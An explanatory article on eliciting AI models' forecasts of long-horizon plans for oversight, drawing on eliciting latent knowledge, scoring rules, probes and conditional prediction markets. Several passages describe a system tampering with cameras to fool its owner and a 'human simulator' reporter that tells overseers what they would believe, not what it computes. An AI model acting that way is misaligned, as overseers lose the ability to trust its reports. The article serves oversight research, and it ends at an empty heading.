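# Eliciting a model's predictions about the consequences of long-horizon plans

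## What is being asked when a model is asked how a plan will turn out?

Eliciting a model's predictions about a plan means asking an AI system what will happen if someone carries the plan out. A long-horizon plan is one whose important results appear only after months or years, or after many dependent steps. This task is part of research on AI oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully judge. The overseer is the person or system that must approve or reject the plan, and may understand it less well than the model does.

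An overseer can usually check a short plan by reading it through, or by letting it run and seeing what happens. A long plan may have more interacting parts than anyone can follow, and by the time the result is in, it may be too late to do anything about it, so the overseer asks the model how the plan will turn out. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes AI agents (models that act in many steps, using tools) as increasingly working in settings with long chains of interdependent decisions and consequences that may be irreversible.

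Suppose a city with old water mains can either rebuild its water system now (plan A) or repair pipes only as they fail (plan B). The city council, as overseer, asks a model for the probability that supply is uninterrupted in ten years. The council's engineers can check the drawings for a pumping station, but they cannot trace how a rebuilt network, a growing population and a decade of weather will interact, and the council cannot wait ten years before choosing.

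Developers already train models to give answers of this form. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes a language model trained to write a short account of what may happen next and estimate how likely its current plan is to succeed if followed. The paper's stated aim is narrower than full counterfactual reasoning. A model that plans well may still fail to foresee the effects of its plan. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* gives the example of a household robot that plans to open a window to let smoke out but fails to anticipate that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill.

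### The SmartVault

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

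The core of that system is a predictor. It takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then searches for action sequences whose predicted videos the second model rates highly. People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, and the owner can judge those only by the predicted video.

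A video can look good even when the diamond is gone, because the action sequence might have swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. More cameras would help somewhat, though a sufficiently capable system might defeat those too. But to predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. Christiano and his co-authors call this latent knowledge, meaning information that a model uses internally and that its overseer cannot observe. They propose asking the model for it with plain questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

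The reporter is the part of the system that answers questions. It shares the predictor's internal computation and turns it into replies in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on simple episodes, where people are confident about what happened, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues explain why the hope may fail by imagining that the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets, networks of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. The reporter they want, the direct translator, works out the human's variable from the predictor's. The reporter they fear, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its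 answer. Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, accordingly identifies the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

On episodes that people understand, the two reporters give identical answers, so training does not favour the honest one. If the people who label the data make a mistake, training favours the simulator, which copies the mistake. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. In the city example, a human simulator would report what the council's engineers would conclude after reading plan A. It would leave out any flaw they would miss, regardless of what the model has computed about the pipes.

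The SmartVault questions are worded in the present tense, but they are about predicted futures. The predictor evaluates actions that nobody has taken yet, and a question about the pedestal refers to the pedestal at the end of a video that no camera has recorded yet. An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers conditional questions, such as how a person would answer something next week if the system took one action now and another later. The appendix leaves open whether a model can reasonably be expected to answer them. The only reason it gives for thinking this plausible is that any agent that plans over long horizons has to consider such cases anyway, at least implicitly. The question an overseer would most like to ask, how good an action's consequences are, is well outside what the paper's methods aim to answer.

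### A corroded pipe, a drought and a tap

The council could put three quite different questions to its model, and they differ in what would make an answer right.

The question could be whether the main under the river has already lost half its wall to corrosion. The model may have inferred this hidden present fact from years of pressure readings, and the council can check it today by sending someone to dig. Friedl et al. would call such a fact latent, meaning hidden from the party asking, whether or not the model has direct access to it. A latent fact can later be observed. Their example is Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

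A council choosing between two plans could ask a model whether the region will have a severe drought within ten years. No investigation can settle that now, but the answer doesn't depend on which plan the council picks. One forecast therefore serves for both plans, and the council can check it by the end of the ten years.

Or the city could ask whether supply will be uninterrupted in ten years. This question has a separate answer for each of the two plans, and the city will only see the answer for the plan it follows tested. A forecast can also affect whether supply is interrupted, since people who read it may act on it.

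Economists draw the line between the drought and the water supply with an umbrella and a rain dance. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, write the payoff as π, the decision as X and the outcome as Y, and split the effect of the decision in two:

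dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the decision's direct value, with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is very useful in rain and useless in sunshine, so estimating this term requires predicting Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X is how much the decision changes the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. This factor is zero for the umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. The rain dance has a direct term of zero, because dancing helps only if it brings rain. The city faces both problems, since the value of extra reservoir capacity depends on a drought that the council cannot influence, while the rebuild itself changes how often pipes burst.

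Real cases sometimes involve both predicting an outcome and estimating the effect of an action. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to predict which patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for the elderly, would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, since those patients endure a painful operation for little benefit. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them, and they wanted to predict how long a patient would live rather than estimate the operation's effect.

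The council's third question also includes the other two. If the model gives plan B a low probability, the number might be based on a corroded main, which the council could confirm by digging, or on an expected drought, which nobody can confirm yet. It might also be based on how quickly the model expects repair crews to respond eight years from now. An overseer who receives only the number cannot tell which of these it is based on.

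### Conditional forecasts

An answer to the question about supply is a conditional forecast, meaning the probability of an outcome given that some condition is found to hold, written P(outcome | condition). The council wants one number for P(uninterrupted supply | plan A) and another for P(uninterrupted supply | plan B).

Conditions can be stacked, and this is useful when a distant question is too vague to answer in one go. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, recommends the method for very long-run questions and for disruptive technology, where forecasters have little history to lean on. The forecaster picks some related event that would change the answer, estimates how likely it is, and then estimates the outcome with it and without it. Suppose that under plan A a model gives severe drought a probability of 0.25, uninterrupted supply a probability of 0.5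 if the drought comes, and 0.9 if it does not. Then the forecast for plan A is

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8

In Molly's example, an expert starts at 10 per cent and arrives at 13 per cent after going through these steps. The steps are useful mainly because they let other people see where the number came from and dispute any part they think is wrong.

### Scoring a probability

If supply fails, that alone does not make the model's answer of 0.8 wrong, since the model left a probability of 0.2 for failure. The usual approach is to give each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known and average the penalties over many forecasts. One such penalty is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower loss is better. A forecast of 0.8 therefore has a loss of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if supply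 is uninterrupted and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is not.

The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about forecasters "playing the system" by announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected. His formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values run from 0 to 2, double those of the modern version.

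A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. In the formulation that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use, a rule is proper if forecasters who want the lowest expected penalty can do no better than to state the probability they really hold, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The Brier loss is strictly proper. If a forecaster's real probability is q and the stated one is p, the expected loss is

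q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second term is zero only when p equals q. If the real probability is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected loss of 0.16, and stating either 0.6 or 1 raises it to 0.20.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.32 by stating 0.8 but only 0.2 by claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The guarantee for proper rules also depends on the forecast not affecting the event, which weather forecasters can take for granted.

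There is some disagreement about which proper rule to use. Molly dislikes the Brier score and points readers to arguments for the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by −log of the probability it gave to what happened, but concedes that the two often differ little in practice. They differ greatly at extreme probabilities. A model that gives plan A a probability of 1 and is wrong has a Brier loss of 1 but an infinite logarithmic loss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an overseer who cares most about rare disasters has reason to choose the rule carefully.

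### Calibration

A score measures the overall quality of forecasts in one number, while calibration is the narrower property that events given probability p happen in about a share p of cases. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) gives a medical example, in which 30 per cent of the people whom a calibrated classifier assigns a 30 per cent risk turn out to have the disease. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) says calibration addresses the basic question of how to interpret a predicted probability when we can observe only whether the event happened. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of forecasts, and a single answer about one city's water supply is not enough to test it.

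Brier tabulated 85 probability forecasts of rain and found that when forecasters gave a probability of 80 per cent or more, it rained only about half the time. It did rain more often when they gave higher probabilities, so he suggested that they adjust their scale.

The opposite fault, being calibrated but uninformative, is harder to spot. In a smaller set of ten forecasts from Brier, it rained three times. A forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 every day would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on his formula. The real forecasts scored a better 0.19 because they gave high probabilities on some days and low ones on others. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this concentration sharpness, and hold that a forecaster should aim for as much of it as calibration allows. The Brier score rewards both calibration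 and sharpness, and *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) adds that it is harder to stay calibrated while making more informative predictions.

Sharpness is most of what the council needs from the model's predictions. Suppose that, across all plans, 70 per cent of cities have uninterrupted supply after ten years. A model that answered 0.7 for every city and every plan would be calibrated across the whole set, but it would give plan A and plan B the same number, so the council couldn't use its predictions to choose between them.

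## Does a model have latent knowledge of an outcome that has not happened?

The model cannot have latent knowledge of whether the city's water supply will fail in the next ten years, because the outcome has not happened and inspecting today's pipes would not settle it. The model may still contain a probability of failure, or a spread of possible futures from which someone could calculate that probability. An overseer could not hope to elicit more than this about the outcome.

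*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines the task generally. A forecaster has an information set, which is everything available before the forecast, and a query that specifies the target, the horizon and the kind of answer. Using only that information, it reports a probability distribution for a target that people will observe later. A single best figure summarizes this distribution. For a yes-or-no question like the council's, one probability specifies the whole distribution.

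### A thousand futures for plan B

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe one way a model could contain such a distribution and a reporter could read it. They replace the SmartVault's simplified predictor with a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that models its data using a list of hidden numbers, z. Each z represents one possible course of events, including parts that no sensor records.

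The network has three components. The first, p(z | before, action), gives the probability of each course of events z, given the sensor readings so far and the planned action. The second, p(z | before, action, after), also takes the later readings into account. The third, p(after | z), gives the probability of the later readings for a particular z. Training penalises the network when its z explains the later readings badly, and when the first component's probabilities differ from the second's.

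For plan B, "before" would be the city's pressure logs and repair records to date, "action" would be the policy of repairing pipes as they fail, and "after" would be the next ten years of readings. One z drawn from the first component might contain a dry summer in year four and a burst main in year seven that cuts off two districts, while another might contain ten uneventful years.

The reporter receives a question and a single z, and answers for the world that z describes. In that world, supply either was interrupted or it wasn't, so the reporter can be right or wrong about a sampled future even though the real future hasn't happened yet.

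To turn these answers into a probability, Christiano and colleagues give a short program that draws z many times, puts the question to the reporter each time and divides the count for each answer by the total. Suppose the council's model generates 1,000 futures for plan B and the reporter answers "yes, uninterrupted" in 650 of them. The forecast is 650/1,000 = 0.65. Because the draws are random, another 1,000 would give a slightly different figure, with a standard error of

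√(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

About 95 per cent of such runs would land within 0.03 of the model's own probability. This margin matters when two plans have similar probabilities. If plan A came out at 0.68 from the same number of draws, the gap of 0.03 would have a standard error of about 0.021 and could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 draws for each plan, the standard error would fall below 0.007.

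The sampling error measures only how closely the count matches the model's probability. If the model has learned nothing about tree roots breaking pipes, a million draws will give a very precise figure that leaves out that risk.

Asking about one future at a time also makes the reporter easier to train. Christiano and colleagues point out that people struggle to grade a probability. If the diamond stays in the room, it is hard to tell whether a reporter that gave this a 10 per cent chance was clearly worse than one that gave it 90 per cent. A person can grade a yes-or-no answer about a particular course of events much more confidently.

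The human simulator, the reporter that gives the answer a person would reach, is still a danger here. Christiano and colleagues work through the difference in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that move about. Both reporters add up probabilities over the predictor's possible histories h:

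direct translator: Σ P(h) × [1 if the object is there in h, otherwise 0]

human simulator: Σ P(h) × P_human(object is there | what a person would see in h)

This world is deterministic, so its future is already fixed. But the predictor has only a distribution over histories, because it has incomplete information about which cells are alive now.

In the city's case, suppose supply fails in 350 of the 1,000 futures, but in 100 of those the meters jam and show normal pressure. A direct translator gives a 0.65 probability of success. A human simulator gives 0.75, because it counts those 100 futures as successes when the engineers would see nothing wrong. Drawing more futures would not reduce this error.

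### Trained in hindsight, used in foresight

Developers would train this reporter on draws from the second component, whose input includes the later readings, because people can label an answer only after they have seen what happened. The council would then use the reporter on draws from the first component, which has only data up to the present.

The change is harmless if the two sorts of z look alike, and the penalty on the difference between them pushes the network to make them alike. But the penalty applies on average, over the events in the training data. A sampled future might contain an event that no record contains, such as a software fault that stops every pump at once, and the reporter will have had no training on that kind of z. Longer horizons leave more room for such events and provide fewer complete records to learn from. A complete record for plan B would have to come from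 a city that followed a similar policy for ten years and kept its readings.

### When there is no forecast to report

The council is more likely to consult a large language model than a variational autoencoder, and a language model may contain nothing that corresponds to p(z | before, action).

The model may never have computed the forecast. Christiano and colleagues offer some informal signs that a model knows something, without claiming that all of them are necessary. One sign is that a feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking lowered the model's loss in training. A language model that has read thousands of maintenance reports could well have such a feature for how old iron pipes fail, because it helps to predict the text. But it may not have one for this city's supply in ten years. The council's question may cause the model to work out an answer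 for the first time. That answer could be useful, but the council would not have uncovered latent knowledge.

The model may also take shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues describe the model as considering each possible world explicitly, but they add in a footnote that in practice it probably uses heuristics to predict features of a world without working through the details. The model could get a number from a rule such as "cities that put off replacing pipes have interruptions" without generating any future in which a particular main bursts in a particular year. The council would then have no sampled futures to ask about.

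There is some evidence that real forecasting models use shortcuts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that the company Eternis trained to answer questions about coming news events. The smaller model was correct 86 to 94 per cent of the time when an article in the prompt mentioned the right answer, and 26 to 33 per cent of the time when none did. This gap suggests that the model was picking out an answer mentioned in the prompt more than working through possible futures.

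They also made the larger model answer without writing out any reasoning. On 67 per cent of test questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning, and its stated confidence barely changed. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. So the model has some sort of forecast before it writes anything, which is encouraging for elicitation. But a model that settles on an answer that quickly has probably simulated only a few steps, far fewer than a ten-year plan involves.

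A third possibility is that the model's probabilities contradict one another. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's stated confidence depends on the wording of the request, and that most benchmarks use only one wording. Suppose the council asks its model whether supply will be uninterrupted and gets 0.65, then asks whether supply will fail and gets 0.45. These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the model has no single probability to report honestly.

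Counting sampled answers doesn't solve this problem. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. When Sarfati and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 2.0, the average share of answers that matched a question's most common answer fell from 66 to 30 per cent, while the model's stated confidence stayed near 50 per cent. If the council asked a language model the same question 1,000 times, the number of "yes" answers would depend partly on the temperature the operator had chosen.

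### Actions that nobody has taken

Generating futures for plan B requires supposing an action that may never be taken. Christiano and colleagues needed answers about such actions for a proposal in which people's future selves judge a plan. They hoped to get these answers because, they argued, long-range planners must consider such cases anyway.

The argument is most convincing for a system that chose the plan itself. The SmartVault's search compares many sequences of actions and predicts the result of each, so the predictions must exist somewhere. Christiano and colleagues think questions about alternatives are relatively easy in that situation. They expect them to be much harder when the system has to reason about other agents weighing their own options, and think it fairly plausible that this problem will remain open even after someone works out how to elicit plain facts.

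Plan B's result depends on many such agents, including the later councils that decide which repairs to pay for and the residents who may or may not accept higher bills. The model also did no planning itself, because the council's engineers drew up the plans. Planners must consider consequences, but that is no reason to think this model had considered plan B before the council asked about it.

### What would make a forecast honest?

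Friedl and colleagues define honesty formally, using causal influence diagrams. These are networks of variables joined by arrows that show what affects what, with special nodes for a system's decisions and its reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means the system can see that variable when it decides. In one example, a weather reporter sees temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and must say whether the sun was shining. The sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers cannot observe it, so no arrow leads from the sunshine to the reward.

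The system has its own subjective version of the diagram, which may differ from the true one. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable value according to the subjective version. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the system observes)

An honest answer can be false. If a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time and repeats one of their mistakes, the referee is being honest but not truthful.

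Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable system's honest answers coincide with the true ones, provided that the system is in a position to guess correctly. A lemma in their appendix shows that being in this position means that the system's observations fix the answer with probability 1. The council's case does not meet this condition, because today's pressure logs do not fix whether pipes will hold for ten years. The result covers hidden facts that the available evidence settles, but not forecasts of outcomes that the evidence leaves uncertain.

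The definition also doesn't give an overseer enough information to choose between plans. If the model's probability of uninterrupted supply is 0.8 under plan A and 0.65 under plan B, the honest answer for both is "uninterrupted". Likewise, if plan B carries a 3 per cent risk of contaminated water, the honest answer is that there will be no contamination. If a council expects an interruption to cost 400 million, plan A's lower risk is worth (0.8 − 0.65) × 400 = 60 million, but the council needs both probabilities to calculate this.

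Friedl and colleagues define honesty for assertions instead of probabilities because assertions are conceptually clearer and are what language models mostly produce in conversation. They acknowledge that someone could also ask for a probability or an expected value, and that honesty would then need a different definition. For a forecast, the natural definition is that the model states the probability it actually assigns to the outcome, given what it observes and the plan.

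Honesty in this sense is separate from accuracy and calibration. A model that understands water systems poorly can honestly report a bad forecast. A calibrated model can be dishonest, for instance if it assigns a probability of 0.9 to one city and 0.5 to another but reports 0.7 for both.

### The impossibility theorems

Honesty is hard to train because of the evaluator, the person or mechanism that marks the model's answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. They prove two theorems about the consequences of this assumption.

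Theorem 5.1 applies when evaluators make learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. In that case, every robustly capable system, meaning one that earns the highest expected reward in all circumstances, gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own, because matching the evaluator earns the reward. If the council's engineers regularly overlook corrosion at pipe joints when they mark answers, the model learns to leave that corrosion out of its answers. Occasional random slips need not have this effect, since the model cannot predict them.

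Theorem 5.2 applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. Training then cannot distinguish a system that gives its own best guess from one that predicts what the evaluator would say, as with the SmartVault's two reporters. If the training method does not favor either of two equally capable systems, it may produce either one.

Theorem 5.1 depends on restrictive conditions. The best way of answering must change when circumstances change, and the answer must not influence anything else that affects the reward. A forecast that leads the council to choose a plan may well break the second condition. The framework also assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the translation problem central to Christiano and colleagues' work.

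Theorem 5.2 assumes less, but its conclusion is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows that training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator, but gives no estimate of how often this would happen. It also does not rule out methods that favor one of the two systems, for instance because they examine the model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

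Both theorems concern assertions, but the argument behind Theorem 5.2 seems to apply to probabilities too. A model could state its probability that the water will keep flowing, or its probability that the city's records will show that it did. As long as the records in the training data are correct, the two forecasts get the same score.

### Labels that arrive in time

Forecasting has one advantage over the SmartVault, because the outcome eventually provides a label that does not depend on an evaluator's opinion. *AlphaBet* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to forecasting agents, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which provides replayed questions for training and testing them, both use such labels. Their prompts give the model a question, the rules for settling it, the date on which it resolves and an earlier date to treat as today. Developers then use a proper scoring rule to score the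 answer against the actual outcome, so the engineers' habit of overlooking joints no longer matters.

This works only for questions that have already resolved, and most of the available ones are short-range. OpenForesight, the dataset that Sarfati and colleagues used, has about 52,000 training questions. Typical examples are where a rapper's first court hearing will take place and which stadium will host a football match. If the council asks a ten-year question in 2026, the label won't be available until 2036, long after the council has had to choose.

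Developers could use ten-year questions from 2016 instead, but a current model may have read how those turned out. Both prompts tell the model not to rely on memory of the result, but the instruction cannot erase that memory. Developers therefore mostly cannot train on the true outcomes of long plans, and Theorem 5.2 concerns cases where they can train on true outcomes.

Friedl and colleagues draw a related distinction between scoring rules and the elicitation of latent knowledge. A scoring rule gives a model an incentive to be honest when its answer will eventually be scored. Eliciting latent knowledge requires the model to be honest even when no reward will follow, which is the practical situation for a ten-year plan.

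### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also try to read the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, instead of relying on its output. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations while the model stays unchanged.

Sarfati and colleagues at Eternis and Goodfire trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would turn out correct. For the smaller Eternis model, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and the share of forecasts that come true) was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. Its forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were correct only 70 per cent of the time.

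They conclude that activations contain more information than the model can put into words. The evidence from this model's forecasts supports a weaker claim. The researchers also measured how often a randomly chosen correct forecast gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.756 and stated confidence scored 0.758, so the probe was no better at telling correct forecasts from wrong ones, although its confidence figures were better calibrated. Since the researchers had trained the probe on known outcomes, they could have used the same outcomes to correct the stated figures, replacing 0.93 with 0.70, much as Brier advised his rain forecasters to do.

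Results from GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, are better evidence of latent knowledge that the model does not state. The probe scored 0.783 on the ranking measure, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and it kept a clear advantage after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had revealed the answer or probability. For a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the remaining advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

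Another of their experiments supports the view that written reasoning omits some of what influences a forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the smaller Eternis model's prompt, 1,303 times in all. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary random variation. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5 per cent of those 107 cases. If a drought report changed the council's forecast without appearing in the model's explanation, a probe might detect a change, but it would not identify the report as the cause.

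Work on factual questions gives similar evidence, which is sometimes stronger. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence over 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right, while probes on the same questions do noticeably better than chance. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) finds that a simple probe on a reasoning model is well calibrated where the model's own statements are overconfident, and tries to train the model to state the probe's confidence estimate. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds some of this information in the activations before the model has answered, and more of it afterwards. But a factual question already has an answer, which the model may have seen in training. A signal that separates remembered facts from guesses does not necessarily show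 how well the model can predict a future event, such as a burst water main.

Probes can mislead in other ways. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trains probes on the prompt alone to predict features of the model's upcoming answer. These probes forecast the model's behaviour, but the council needs a forecast of the water supply. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a powerful probe can learn a relationship that the model itself does not use. Its own probes for long-range planning gave inconclusive results, even though "long-range" meant only some way ahead in a text.

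Probes also need labels. Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes for the GLM models on 11,835 answers to 3,945 questions whose results were known. Conformal prediction can put a guaranteed limit on a probe's errors, but as *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* explains, the guarantee holds only if the questions used to set it up are interchangeable with the new ones. Questions about court hearings and football fixtures are not interchangeable with questions about what ten years of plan B would lead to, so a guarantee set up on the former would not extend to the latter.

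## What must the question hold fixed for the answer to guide a choice?

A model's honest estimate of the probability of success "given the plan" can still mislead the council, because the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean how often plan A succeeds when councils like this one adopt it, or how likely it would be to succeed if this council adopted it. The two probabilities can differ enough to change the decision.

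Suppose the model assigns equal probability to the city's finances being good or poor. Such councils adopt plan A in 80 per cent of cases when finances are good and 20 per cent when they are poor, and the model's predictions reflect this. Plan A keeps the water running in 90 per cent of cases when finances are good, because the city can afford to finish and maintain the new network, but in only 40 per cent when they are poor.

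If the model hears that the council has adopted plan A, it also learns something about the finances. Good finances now have a probability of 0.8, so the conditional forecast is

P(success | A adopted) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

The council needs an interventional forecast instead, meaning the probability of an outcome if someone puts the plan into effect by choice, written P(outcome | do(plan)). The "do" signifies that the choice carries no news about anything else, so good and poor finances stay equally likely:

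P(success | do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

The difference of 0.15 comes from a confounder, the city's finances, which affect both the choice of plan and the outcome. Adopting plan A would not improve those finances.

Confounding can also make the worse plan look better. Suppose plan B succeeds in 95 per cent of cases with good finances and 45 per cent with poor ones, so it beats plan A by five points either way. Its interventional forecast is 0.70. But 80 per cent of the councils that choose plan B have poor finances, so its conditional forecast is only 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.55. A council that compared this with plan A's conditional forecast of 0.80 would pick plan A.

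If the council knows its finances are good and tells the model, the problem disappears. The forecasts become 0.90 for plan A and 0.95 for plan B, however the council phrases the question. The error in this example comes entirely from the council having information that the model lacks.

A counterfactual forecast predicts what would happen, or would have happened, under a course not taken. Suppose the council adopted plan B, the supply failed, and residents want to know whether plan A would have worked. The choice of plan B and its failure both suggest that finances were poor, and together they raise the probability of poor finances to about 0.98. Plan A's chance of success is then about 0.41, assuming the failure provides no other evidence about how plan A would have done. This figure could help residents decide whom to blame, but the council could not have used it when choosing, because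 it depends on a failure that had not happened yet.

### The dispute over conditional prediction markets

Economists and bloggers have argued for years about whether a similar error undermines conditional prediction markets. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. In *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson applies this to the decision whether to move US troops. One contract pays if the troops move and a war follows, and another pays if the troops move at all. Dividing the first price by the second gives P(war | troops move), which the decision-maker can compare with the probability of war if the troops stay. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson dates the proposal to his 1999 article. He uses the name "futarchy" for its application to government.

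Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), objects that these prices are conditional forecasts, which need not reflect what a decision would cause. One play-money market implied an 18 per cent chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4 per cent if it did not. Traders may have expected NATO and Russian planes to clash. But they may also have thought that leaders willing to declare a no-fly zone would be aggressive in other ways, which would raise the price even if the zone itself were harmless. Anders_H made the general objection in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

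One reply is to let the market make the decision, so that no leader's private motives affect it. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, challenges this with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

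Coin A is slightly better, but traders who expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes will pay more for B. If B turns out to be the heads coin, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the contract pays $1. If it turns out to be the tails coin, its price falls and the traders get their money back. At a price of x, the expected profit from buying B is 0.59 × (1 − x), which is positive for any price below $1. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth a day before the close. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes, traders bid B far above A before the reveal, but the prices were right by the close.

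In a second version, the distortion lasts until the market closes. Each day, the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing which kind of coin B is, so the two events are equally likely to come first. If the market always selects B unless traders learn that it is the tails coin, they break even on B at a price of about 0.74. Even if B had only a 50 per cent chance of being the heads coin, its price would be about 0.67, and the market could close and select B over a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

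The same thing could happen with the water system. Suppose the council will adopt plan B only if next month's survey finds the old pipes sound. A model asked today for P(success | B adopted) should give a high number, because adoption would mean the survey had found the pipes sound. That number is right if the council waits for the survey, but too high if it adopts plan B today.

Hanson accepts that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision draws on information that the prices don't reflect. He would therefore let well-informed decision-makers trade, and clearly announce when the decision will happen. If the timing is uncertain, he would run a new market before each possible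 decision, with "wait" as a third option.

Hanson also considers the problem rare. In the worst case he constructs, a board knows exactly what its company will be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range. He then shows that many other patterns of uncertainty cause little trouble. But he assumed these patterns rather than taking them from records of real decisions, so they provide little evidence of how often a council knows things that a forecaster does not.

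A commenter on Dynomight's essay offers a narrower defence, that the market may still choose the best option even though the prices of unlikely options are unreliable. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that medical scans will show that amputating a leg is a patient's best treatment. Traders can safely bid up the price of amputation before the scans, since they will probably get their money back. But if amputation looked likely to be chosen before the scans came in, they would sell. This defence fails when a decision might come either before or after important news, as in the second coin market.

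Dynomight also offers a proof that changing the payouts cannot solve the problem. Suppose the organiser cancels all bets if the final price is below some cutoff. Two traders might agree about what could happen when the bets stand, but disagree about what the action would lead to when the bets are cancelled. Both expect the same payout at any given price, so their bets cannot reveal that they disagree about the action's overall effect. The proof covers only markets that always cancel bets when the final price is below the cutoff, so it does not apply if the organiser lets some of those bets stand at random.

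### Rolling dice

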